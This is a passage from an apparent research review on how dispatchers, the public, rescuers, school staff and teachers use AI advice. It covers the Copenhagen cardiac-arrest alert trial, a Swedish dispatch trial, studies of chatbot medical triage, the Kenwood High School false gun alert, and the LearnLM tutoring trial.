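Condition alerts have better evidence, because Blomberg and colleagues tested them on live calls. Their trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019 at Copenhagen Emergency Medical Services, which serves 1.8 million people. About 70% of the dispatchers were nurses and the rest were paramedics. The software transcribed each call and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second, using everything said so far. When the probability passed a set threshold, the system randomly showed the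 dispatcher an alert or withheld it.

The alert appeared prominently on her main screen. She was free to ignore it, but if she accepted it, she had instructions to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

The centre received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the software processed only 169,049 because the servers were too small. It flagged 5,847 calls as suspected cardiac arrests, and the researchers randomized 5,242 of these. They then excluded 4,588, mostly because the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry had no record of an arrest. These exclusions included some real arrests, such as those where someone had started CPR before phoning. This left 654 calls to analyse.

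| | Alert shown | Alert hidden | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 | – |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | 0.15 |
| Average time to recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds | 0.90 |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% | 0.47 |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 151 seconds | 149 seconds | 0.82 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared. Those who didn't see it took 22 seconds from when it would have appeared. In 22 calls, dispatchers missed a real arrest with the alert on their screens, an underreliance rate of 6.9%.

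The software itself recognised 85.0% of the cardiac arrests in all the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers (p < 0.001).

### More than four in five alerts were false

The software's sensitivity is the share of real arrests that it recognises. Its specificity, the share of all other calls in which it correctly raises no alert, was 97.4%. A dispatcher needs to know how often an alert is correct. This is the positive predictive value, which depends on how common arrests are as well as on sensitivity and specificity.

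Of the 169,049 calls, 1,110 were about cardiac arrests that happened before an ambulance crew arrived. The software recognised 85.0% of them, which gives about 944 true alerts. It wrongly suspected an arrest in 2.6% of the other 167,939 calls, which gives about 4,370 false ones. The positive predictive value is therefore

944 / (944 + 4,370) = 17.8%

The dispatchers' specificity was 99.6%, only 2.2 percentage points higher than the software's, but the software raised about six and a half times as many false alarms. Just one call in 152 was about an arrest, and when dispatchers suspected one on their own, they were right 55.8% of the time. *Spontaneous trigger words associated with confirmed out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, a much smaller study, reports a similar share, with 51 of 80 suspected arrests (64%) confirmed as real.

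Dispatchers had little chance to learn when to trust the alert, because they saw one about every 65 calls and a correct one about every 370.

When the dispatcher did not suspect an arrest, the alert was right even less often, about once in 70 times by a rough count. Across both groups, dispatchers missed 54 arrests that the software detected. The software also raised 4,283 false alerts among the randomized calls. Dispatchers wrongly suspected an arrest in only about 670 calls, so they must have judged at least 3,600 of those false alerts correctly.

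A dispatcher who ignored every alert she disagreed with would therefore nearly always be right. Ignoring them could still be a bad policy if we weight errors by harm. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that obeying every alert would have caught the 54 missed cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 more ambulances for each extra arrest caught, so obeying is worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as an unnecessary emergency trip.

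### Why the alerts made so little difference

Dispatchers may have stopped trusting the alert because it was usually false. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, considers this plausible, and Blomberg and colleagues call for higher specificity to make the alerts more relevant. But Hildt points out that no study has investigated why the dispatchers did not follow the alerts.

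Hildt also suggests that dispatchers were reluctant to act on the alert because it came without reasons, so they couldn't tell whether it was right. This is a reasonable guess, but neither group in the trial was given explanations, so the result can't show that one would have helped. Highlighting the words that triggered an alert might have persuaded dispatchers to accept more true alerts, but also more false ones, as rationales did in several of the online experiments.

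Dispatchers also had little room to improve. A call entered the trial only if the software suspected an arrest, so the arrests it missed were left out. Dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests that were included, compared with 77.5% of all arrests. According to Hildt, dispatchers and the software tended to miss the same patients, though the software missed fewer.

Blomberg and colleagues planned their trial for 712 cardiac arrests, enough to detect a ten-point improvement in recognition, because the software had beaten dispatchers by ten points in an earlier study. But dispatchers in the group without alerts recognised 90.5% of arrests, so even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points, less than the trial was designed to detect.

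The observed difference was 2.6 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 6.8. The alerts may have had no effect, or they may have helped dispatchers recognise several more arrests in every hundred. A trial would need about 3,500 arrests to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.6 points. Collecting that many at the Copenhagen rate would take seven years.

The size of the trial and the high starting point can explain why the gain in recognition was not significant, but they explain the timing less well. Dispatchers could have recognised arrests up to 20 seconds sooner by acting on the alert, yet the average recognition time did not change. This suggests that most of them handled the call much as they would have without the alert. Distrust, a lack of reasons given with the alerts, and poor preparation could each have caused this, and Blomberg and colleagues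 say in hindsight that they should have given dispatchers more education about the system. The same dispatchers also handled calls with and without alerts, so any skill they learned from the alerts would have made the two groups more alike.

### Calls that mislead both the software and the dispatcher

After the trial, trained auditors reviewed the calls that the software had got wrong. Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *When the machine is wrong*, report that in 31% of the missed arrests, the caller had described a completely different condition. In 28%, the caller said that the patient was breathing normally, and in 23% there was a language barrier. (Some calls may have had more than one of these problems.)

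A dispatcher hears the same misleading description as the software, so both are likely to be wrong about the same calls. The problem isn't limited to cardiac arrests. For *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues interviewed 25 emergency medical staff in the United States, and 19 described how information gets distorted between the caller and the crew. One had several times responded to a call about abdominal pain and found the patient in full cardiac arrest. Another said AI tools meant to fill gaps in this information end up asking a few very basic questions.

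A good question can sometimes correct a misleading description. *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* analysed 375 calls that dispatchers had already treated as arrests. In 32 of them, the caller had confirmed that the patient was breathing, but 22 of those patients were in cardiac arrest. The proportion would be much lower among ordinary calls, but it shows that "yes, he's breathing" doesn't rule out cardiac arrest. Patients in cardiac arrest can gasp or snore for a while, so a dispatcher learns more by asking what the breathing sounds like.

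The false alerts were often easier to understand. In 28% of them, the caller had said the patient was unconscious, which is also a sign of cardiac arrest. In another 13%, the patient showed irreversible signs of death, so CPR would have been pointless. Asking one question could have identified many of these cases.

### A Swedish trial of priority advice

Lee and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18. Only two were randomized trials, and together they showed no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes. One was in Copenhagen. The other tested software that helps decide which of several waiting patients gets the next ambulance. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, analysed 1,245 of these situations at two Swedish centres between 2021 and 2024. All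 the patients were low priority, so a wrong choice was less dangerous than it would be with a cardiac arrest.

When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button. In about half the cases, the software marked the patient with the highest predicted risk, in red if its confidence was high and in orange if it was low. The dispatcher discussed the patients with the nurses who had taken the calls, then decided who would get the ambulance. The researchers counted the decision as correct if the first patient to get an ambulance had the highest early warning score, or tied for it. This score is based on vital signs such as pulse and breathing.

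Dispatchers chose correctly 62.5% of the time without the advice and 68.3% with it (p = 0.047). Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time. Dispatchers picked the patient the software recommended in 80.9% of cases when they saw the advice and 54.0% when they did not. The advice therefore changed roughly a quarter of their decisions.

If the nurses had always followed the software, they would have been right 72.2% of the time. Their overrides lowered their accuracy by about four percentage points, even though they could add information the software didn't have. People with AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, as in most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

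The colours did not help dispatchers choose when to override the software. It was right 78.5% of the time when its confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low, but dispatchers followed it at nearly the same rate (81.7% and 80.3%). Red and orange may both have looked like warnings. Dispatchers had little to gain from using the colours anyway. If they had followed every high-confidence mark and kept their own decisions for the rest, accuracy would have been 71.8%, about the same as following all the advice.

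The gain from 62.5% to 68.3% is only just statistically significant. Some vital signs were missing, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that whether the result is significant can depend on the random numbers used to fill the gaps. They ended the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 situations because the study had to be included in a doctoral thesis. Dispatchers also knew when they were getting advice, and may have pressed the button again when none appeared. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns.

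The Swedish result makes it less likely that the lack of reasons given with the alerts was the main problem in Copenhagen. Swedish dispatchers followed the software four times out of five, even though they saw only a coloured mark unless they clicked for more. But they had asked for the advice, and it always pointed to someone who needed an ambulance, so there were no false alarms. They also had more room to improve. The trials differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered.

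The other 16 studies contain no randomized comparison of dispatchers with and without AI. Eleven developed a model and tested it on past data, but none of these tested it on independent data from elsewhere or checked whether its probabilities were calibrated. Even in these tests, some of the models weren't clearly better than current practice. A model from Taiwan that predicted severe road injuries was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 76.8% for dispatchers. A model from Singapore was more accurate than call-centre staff at sorting patients by urgency (60.8% against 47.6%), but it gave more patients too low a priority (8.1% against 6.7%).

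### How often a stroke alert would be right

A model that does well on past calls can still produce poor alerts, for the same reason as in Copenhagen. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, trained a model on 2,980 recorded calls from Bergen in Norway. The model combined the words of the call with hospital records and prescriptions, which could give a dispatcher information the caller forgets to mention. It had a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6%.

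In the study, 684 of the calls (23%) were about strokes, so an alert from this model would have been right about 54% of the time. Strokes are much rarer in practice. Bergen handles about 56,000 emergency calls a year. Its dispatchers were the first to assess 831 of the stroke patients in the study's two-year sample, or about 415 a year. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would raise around 336 true alerts and 11,300 false ones a year. Only 3% of its alerts would be right, and dispatchers would get about 31 false alerts and fewer than one true alert a day.

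This is a rough estimate, because the study left out children and calls about pregnancy and psychiatric problems. Iversen and colleagues also haven't tuned the threshold yet, and a higher one would reduce false alerts. For comparison, *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* (Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues, 2024) cites the team's earlier finding that dispatchers in Oslo recognised 77% of strokes, with a positive predictive value of 16%.

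Iversen and colleagues also tried the model on calls that dispatchers had got wrong. It recognised nine of 14 strokes that the dispatchers had missed. Of 41 patients wrongly suspected of having a stroke, it ruled out a stroke in only nine and would have confirmed the dispatcher's mistake in the other 32. The groups are very small, but the model looks more useful for catching missed strokes than for correcting false suspicions.

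### Bias that a single call can't reveal

A dispatcher handling a police call may have to check whether the AI's advice would have been different if the call had involved someone else. Guey and colleagues tested this with 15 pairs of invented emergency calls. In the religion and race pairs, only one version included a detail such as Islamic dress or the description of a suspect as a Black man. In the gender pairs, the person was a woman in one version and a man in the other. Eleven language models gave each call one of five priority levels. Each model rated every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, which produced 19,800 answers in total.

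Six of the pairs described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a fight. In these, the detail changed the average priority by 0.015 of a level. The other nine described more ambiguous situations, such as someone loitering near a monument, and the average change was 0.207, about 14 times as large. The priority moved by at least half a level in 34 combinations of model, scenario and language, all of which came from ambiguous calls.

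The changes sometimes went against stereotype. In English, the models raised the priority by an average of 0.39 levels when a man who abandoned a bag in a subway station appeared to be Muslim, but lowered it by 0.23 when a man loitering near a monument appeared to be Muslim. They also lowered it by 0.22 when a caller said that the man following them home was Black, which could delay help for the caller. The average effect of gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while the effect of race was about twice as large in English.

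A dispatcher sees only one version of a call, so she cannot notice any of this. Her own judgement is also less reliable in ambiguous cases. Guey and colleagues cite an analysis of 515,155 police calls in which dispatchers correctly classified 93% of incidents still in progress and 83% of the others.

The agency therefore has to check for bias before it buys a system and again after each update. Guey and colleagues have published their scenarios and code, so an agency can run the same pairs through a model and add local ones in the languages its callers speak. The audit included no dispatchers, so it can't show how much of the bias would remain after a dispatcher checked the output. Presenting the output as a flag might reduce the bias's effect on the dispatcher's decision, as it did in Adam and colleagues' crisis hotline experiment.

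### Time pressure

Norwegian regulations require centres to answer 90% of calls to the medical emergency number within ten seconds. In interviews with Jamtli and colleagues, 15 dispatchers in Oslo said that when the centre is busy, this requirement makes them cut calls short and ask less about medical history and medication, and gives them less chance to consult someone when in doubt. They would need the same time, information and advice to check an AI alert.

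Time pressure could lead one dispatcher to rely too much on AI advice and another to rely on it too little. Hou and colleagues summarise studies in which people relied more on AI when they had little time to look at a problem before the advice arrived. People who had enough time after it arrived evaluated the advice better and followed it less blindly. According to other work they cite, however, stress can also make people reject correct solutions.

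In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers had only seconds and the alert hardly affected them. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers had longer and usually took the advice. Neither trial varied the time available, so they don't settle whether time explains the difference. The Swedish dispatchers' median time from pressing the button to sending an ambulance was 96 seconds with the advice and 202 without, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

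Rules may matter more than trust when dispatchers have no time to think. Many of the Oslo dispatchers said they follow their written protocol exactly, and some send an ambulance whenever a call meets one of its criteria, even if they doubt the patient needs one. Hou and colleagues describe a similar result from a simulated cardiac emergency, in which paramedics under stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, while their communication and overall performance got worse. An alert that triggers a rehearsed step might therefore work better than one that leaves the dispatcher to decide what to do, but it could also lead dispatchers to follow false alerts just as faithfully.

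### An operating procedure for alerts

The procedure below is for a cardiac arrest alert. No trial has tested it as a whole, and the centre's medical director would have to approve the questions and the response.

The centre should set the alert threshold using its own recorded calls and outcomes from ambulance crews or hospitals. For each possible threshold, it can count how many cardiac arrests the alert would catch that dispatchers missed, and how many extra ambulances would go out. Copenhagen's threshold meant 28 extra ambulances for each of these arrests. A centre with few ambulances might accept only 15, so it would have to raise the threshold and miss some of these arrests. It should also work out how many alerts each dispatcher would see per shift, and how many would be correct.

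When an alert appears, the dispatcher should have a fixed response that she has practised:

1. Ask whether the patient is awake, and what the breathing looks and sounds like.
2. Send the full cardiac arrest response and start CPR instructions, unless the answers clearly rule out an arrest.
3. If they do rule it out, dismiss the alert with one click on a reason, such as "awake and talking".

The dispatcher has about 20 seconds for the questions. If the caller can't answer them in that time, the dispatcher should treat the alert as true. An alert is still useful if an ambulance has already left for another reason, because the dispatcher can upgrade the response and start CPR instructions. In the small study of trigger words, dispatchers first suspected two thirds of the confirmed cardiac arrests while the ambulance was on its way.

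Dismissed alerts should go automatically to a supervisor for a second check, because a busy dispatcher may not ask for help. The supervisor should listen to the call and not just read the alert, so that a transcription error doesn't mislead both of them. The workload looks manageable, since Copenhagen's software would have raised about 16 alerts a day across the whole centre if it had processed every call.

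The supervisor would find it harder to stay alert than to keep up with the alerts. At Copenhagen's rates, the supervisor would see roughly 70 dismissed alerts a week, and only one would be a real cardiac arrest. People tend to miss targets this rare, so the centre should test supervisors with recordings of past arrests that dispatchers overlooked.

Lee and colleagues recommend keeping a record of AI outputs, overrides and final decisions, and having a fallback for when the system fails or the audio is incomplete. For each alert, the log should contain:

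- the time of the alert, the software version and the threshold
- what the dispatcher did, when she did it and her reason for any override
- the supervisor's decision
- what the ambulance crew or hospital found

The log also needs to show when the software was not working. In Copenhagen, server problems made it miss a quarter of all calls, and dispatchers could not tell whether it was running unless an alert appeared. A status light on the screen would stop them from taking the lack of an alert during an outage as a sign that the patient was not in cardiac arrest.

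Dispatchers should see the outcomes too. Dispatchers in Oslo said they rarely learn how their calls turned out, which makes it hard to improve. A monthly list of each dispatcher's alerts, with the hospital's findings next to her decisions, would show her which overrides were right. The centre can use the same list to recalculate the alerts' positive predictive value and decide whether to move the threshold.

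## Field responders, school staff and the public acting on AI in an emergency

Members of the public have to decide whether to call a dispatcher, and many now ask a chatbot first. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a study of how chatbots advise patients on urgency, cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41%, or roughly one in eight American adults, said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. These people have to judge the chatbot's advice without a protocol or a supervisor, and usually without medical training.

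### Asking a chatbot whether to go to hospital

In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well people use chatbots to make medical decisions. The university's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the trial. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used their usual sources, mainly Google.

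The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the trial's three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. The figures below come from a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Study* (2026).

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The 1,298 participants, all in Britain, did no better with a chatbot than without one. The models nearly always identified a relevant condition when given the whole scenario, but most people using them failed to identify one.

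The second row matters more in an emergency, and the models accounted for a large part of the errors there. Someone who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would still have chosen wrongly about 44% of the time. The conversation seems to have added about 12 percentage points to that error rate.

Bean and colleagues found that people often didn't know which details the chatbots needed. The chatbots also gave very different answers to slightly different questions, and users struggled to tell the good advice in the replies from the bad.

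In one scenario, the patient had a bleed on the brain. One participant described a stiff neck, light sensitivity and the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly told them to go to hospital. Another reported the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible". The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reprints GPT-4o's reply, which suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room. The second participant saw only their own conversation, so they had no way of knowing that one adjective could matter so much. Dispatchers are in a similar position because they hear only one version of a call.

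When people asked chatbots for health advice, about half of the mistakes appeared to be the user's, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. The researchers examined only about 30 conversations in detail, out of a collection that *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) puts at 1,800. If the estimate comes from those 30, the true share could easily be a third or two thirds.

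People may also describe their own pain better than pain they have only read about. The models in the trial are also old. OpenAI told CNA that it has since retired its model from the trial and that its newer models are much better at health questions, but its evidence for the improvement was internal.

### What newer models change

Repeating Bean's trial with 2026 models would show how much of the problem remains. Testing the models alone can't show this, because the older models also did much better when tested without human users.

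In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on written cases in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The chatbot gave advice that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home.

The first figure has been applied more broadly than the evidence supports. In July, the researcher Nick Tiller said in WTOP News' *ChatGPT Health wants to help inform you about your health* (2026) that in 52% of genuine emergencies the chatbot recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) traces the number to four cases, two of an asthma attack and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested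 16 versions of each case, and the chatbot was wrong on 33 of the 64. This is worrying for those two illnesses but is weak evidence about strokes or heart attacks.

In the small pilot *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies among ten cases, though they sometimes advised more urgent care than necessary or suggested several conflicting actions.

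Conflicting advice is hard for a lay user to deal with, even if each part of it is reasonable. *CARE-Bench* gives an example in which someone asks about dizziness and the reply combines self-care advice, a list of signs that call for urgent care, and a request for more information. A doctor could work out which part applies, but a dizzy person at home may pick the part they were hoping for.

One remedy is for the software to ask the questions, so that users don't have to guess which details matter. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a study offered to 5,960 American adults. The study compared a chatbot that had few instructions with two that guided people through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and more of the people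 who had them felt prepared. However, participants were not deciding whether to seek care.

Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study closer to that decision. Cotte and colleagues looked at what patients intended to do after using a dedicated AI symptom checker, and what care they actually received. The checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care, which suggests that the poor results in Bean's trial may not apply to every kind of medical AI.

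Until there is better evidence, someone with worrying symptoms could let a chatbot persuade them to seek care sooner, but never to delay it. Under this policy, a person who was about to phone for help would still phone, even if the chatbot recommended resting in a dark room. The policy will cause some unnecessary trips, given how often ChatGPT Health overstated the urgency, but calling a nurse line could prevent some of them.

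A clinician can also watch a patient's conversation with a chatbot. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a study in which 98 patients talked to Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, before an appointment. Clinicians monitored the conversations and could step in. They never had to stop one for safety, but they clarified medical points in five and flagged one invented statement. With a sample this small, the true rate of safety stops could still be about 3%. The patients had already booked an urgent appointment, so they didn't depend on the chatbot to tell them to get help.

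### Supervising a search-and-rescue drone

A rescuer working with a drone that chooses its own next step is on the loop, as were the clinicians watching AMIE. An explanation of the drone's plan is useful only if the rescuer can understand it before a wrong move causes harm.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested a way to shorten such explanations. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent is software that chooses actions using explicit goals, facts it treats as true, and a tree of plans. For example, the goal "support search and rescue" might sit at the top of the tree, with "guide a responder" and "deliver supplies" below it and single actions at the bottom.

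To explain an action in full, the software collects the goals above it in the tree, the conditions that made it possible, and the reasons for not choosing the alternatives. For a contrastive explanation, it finds the point in the tree where the chosen action and the alternative diverge, then leaves out the goals and conditions they share.

Suppose a drone has accepted a task to deliver supplies and is flying towards the depot. Its full explanation gives seven reasons in about 50 words, including its overall goal and the state of its battery. Its contrastive explanation gives two reasons in 16 words: the drone doesn't have the supplies yet and hasn't reached the depot. At four words a second, the full explanation takes about 13 seconds to read and the contrastive one about four.

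These reasons come from the same tree that the software uses to choose its actions, so they are more likely to be faithful than a rationale that a language model writes afterwards. The explanations can still contain mistakes. In Winikoff's materials, a person put the reasons into English, and the full explanation for the depot flight mentions a task to guide the responder, although the drone's task was to deliver supplies.

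Winikoff recruited adults online and analysed responses from 104 of them. They read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Median trust in the drone, on a five-point scale, was 3.67 with contrastive explanations and 3.5 with none. Winikoff gives the median for full explanations as 3.17 in one place and 3.0 in another. People trusted the drone significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones (p = 0.042), but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation.

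In one scenario, a drone with a low battery agrees to guide a responder but then flies towards a charging station. People who read the full explanation were less confident that the drone had done the right thing than people who read no explanation (p = 0.012). Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can reduce confidence.

The short, contrastive explanation for this flight covered only why the drone wasn't already charging its battery: it hadn't reached the station yet. A responder left alone on a hillside would more likely ask, "Why are you leaving instead of guiding me?" The useful answer is that the battery is low, but the short explanation leaves that out. When participants compared the two versions, they clearly preferred the full one.

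Winikoff attributes people's preference in one of the pancake scenarios to a similar mismatch and recommends letting users specify which alternative they have in mind. A rescuer may not have a hand free to type, so a designer could offer buttons for the most likely questions, such as "Why not stay with me?" The answer should also include when the drone will return, because the rescuer has to decide whether to wait.

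The drone acted sensibly in all three scenarios and participants had no decisions to make, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation would help someone stop a drone that was heading the wrong way. Higher trust would be harmful in that case. Winikoff also excluded 27 people whose answers to two sets of trust questions were inconsistent, which could have affected the results because trust was one of the main outcomes.

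Research on emergency work in the field has the same gap. Hou and colleagues interviewed working ambulance staff, but interviews can't measure how many AI errors people catch. Durdova, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, surveyed 497 members of the German public about AI support for doctors who advise ambulance crews remotely. Acceptance was moderate, at 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 4. But the researchers had told participants that the doctor would still make every decision, so the survey gives little evidence about systems that act by themselves. None of these studies measured what real responders decide when an AI is wrong. An agency could test this by staging an exercise in which a drone sometimes follows a bad plan, then measuring how often the crew steps in and how long they take.

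### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers pointed their guns at Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The Baltimore Banner reports that he had been chatting with friends after football practice and had put an empty Doritos bag in his pocket. The officers handcuffed him, searched him and found only the bag.

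The school district uses Omnilert software to look for guns in images from more than 7,000 cameras. According to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*, Omnilert said the lighting, the colours on the bag of chips and the way it was held had caused the alert.

Under the district's rules, trained safety staff review each alert and either validate or cancel it. They notify the police only if they validate it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

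| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three people review and cancel it: the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and a school safety facilitator with the county police |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

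The reviewers correctly cancelled the alert in about two minutes. But the software also notifies principals and other staff of alerts and cancellations "for awareness", and KVIA reports that the principal, Kate Smith, did not immediately realise that the reviewers had cancelled this one. She passed the alert on eleven minutes after the cancellation.

Human reviewers checked alerts on the official route to the police, but the awareness notices opened a second route that bypassed them. The reviewers had rejected the camera system's alert about an object that looked like a gun, but by the time the first officer arrived, the alert had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Someone in the police department had known for 17 minutes that the alert was false, but the officers on their way to the school apparently did not know.

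Better explanations for the reviewers would not have changed the outcome, because a correct review is useless if its result doesn't reach the person who acts. Each extra recipient also adds a chance that someone will miss the result. Suppose 20 people receive the notices, and each has a 1% chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police. If those chances are independent, a false alert brings officers to the school 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰), even if the reviewers never make a mistake.

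Afterward, the district said it would add reminders about awareness notices to its annual safety training. Administrators with concerns are to contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools directly. The police department said it would remind school officers of the procedure for after-hours calls. Councilman Julian Jones, a former fire chief who had asked for a review, said that serious incidents have "multiple failure points", according to the Baltimore Banner.

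These changes mostly depend on people remembering the right procedure during a frightening few minutes. The district could also change the software so that a cancellation replaces the original alert on every screen, and anyone who opens the old message sees "cancelled at 7:06". If principals received alerts only after the review, people could die during the two-minute wait in a real shooting. As a compromise, the district could send the alert immediately, marked "not yet reviewed", with a button that connects the principal to the reviewers. Police call-takers could ask whether a person or a camera system detected the reported weapon, and phone the safety office if it was a camera system.

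### A checking routine for volunteers and aid workers

A disaster volunteer may have little experience and no safety office to phone. Suppose that after a flood, an AI tool summarises text messages from ten villages. It ranks Village A first for help and reports no urgent needs in Village B. The volunteer has one truck and a few minutes to decide where to send it.

1. **Decide what happens if the output is wrong.** An unnecessary trip to Village A wastes an afternoon, but people in Village B could go without clean water.
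2. **Check one important fact against something the AI did not write.** The volunteer could open the original messages from Village A or phone someone there.
3. **Ask what is missing.** Village B may have sent no messages because the phone mast is down.
4. **Find out whether someone has already checked.** Another team may have visited Village B an hour ago.
5. **Pass on the result with its status.** For example: "The AI put Village A first. I phoned and confirmed it. Nobody has reached Village B." The driver should repeat this back.

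The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's May 2026 guide, *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, makes many of the same points. Its sample checklist has eleven questions, including whether someone has verified the output against trusted sources, whether the output could harm the people it is meant to help, and whether it reflects "genuine need or a gap in our data", which is the question to ask about Village B.

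Several of the other questions are better answered before the flood, including who trained the model, whether the tool compromises the organisation's neutrality, and how an affected person can challenge a decision. An organisation could answer these when it chooses the tool and again after each major update. A volunteer beside a truck can't find out the answers, and going through all eleven questions each time would probably turn the checklist into a formality.

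The Academy also advises organisations to give the check to someone with the knowledge and authority to act on it, make overriding easy, record every override and name a person who is accountable for each decision. This advice is sensible, but the five steps leave it out because an individual volunteer can't arrange it. The checklist also doesn't cover what went wrong at Kenwood, where the result of a review didn't reach the person who would act on it.

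The guide goes too far in claiming that checking a finding always takes less time than acting on a flawed one would waste. Suppose the tool sorts 400 requests for blankets and puts one in 50 in the wrong pile. If each mistake takes five minutes to fix and each check takes two, checking all 400 would take more than 13 hours and save only 40 minutes. The volunteer should still check every request for a medical evacuation and look through the blanket pile for evacuation requests misfiled there.

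## Teachers and tutors reviewing AI output

Teachers have the same problem as the volunteer with the blanket requests, because they cannot check everything an AI tool writes for a class. How much they should check depends on which of three jobs they are doing.

| Job | What the teacher sees | What she knows that the AI doesn't | Time for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving messages before students see them | The draft, the question and the chat so far | Whether the student is losing patience | About 11 seconds |
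| Reviewing grades and feedback | The student's work, the marking scheme, and the suggested mark or comment | What she taught, and which unusual answers are acceptable | Ten seconds or more for a short answer, about four minutes for an essay |
| Acting on dashboards or alerts | A summary of a student's answers or effort | Whether the student was ill, guessing or in a hurry to leave | A minute or two to ask the student |

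The 11 seconds is a calculation from the LearnLM trial, explained below. The other times are estimates.

### Approving every message

LearnLM is a Google model trained for teaching. Google and Eedi, an online maths platform, tested it in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025 and reported the results in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The trial included 165 students aged 13 to 15.

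When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform gave either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. It randomly assigned 91 students to hints and 74 to chats. For each chat, it again chose at random whether a tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them for a tutor to approve, edit or replace. The same 17 tutors wrote messages and reviewed drafts. All were qualified teachers, and 15 had taught for at least six years. Students saw the same screen in both kinds of chat.

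The tutors sent 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts (74.4%) without changes. Of their 926 edits and rewrites, 44.3% adjusted the pace of the conversation, 33.6% made the facts or context clearer, and 19.5% changed the tone. LearnLM was instructed to ask questions rather than give away answers, and it often kept asking why an answer was right when the student wanted to move on. The tutor had to notice that the student had had enough, and an explanation of the draft would not have helped with that, because the draft was good teaching in general.

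| Support after a mistake | Right on the second attempt | Right on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a tutor checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the better test of learning, because the next unit covered a new topic. Students did 5.5 percentage points better after a supervised LearnLM chat than after a chat with a human tutor alone. The 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true difference is in that range if the statistical model is right. Supervised LearnLM is therefore probably better, but it could also make no difference or be slightly worse. The interval may also be too narrow, because the 704 answers compared came from at most 74 students. The published analysis adjusts for each student's earlier performance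 but doesn't mention adjusting for several answers coming from the same student.

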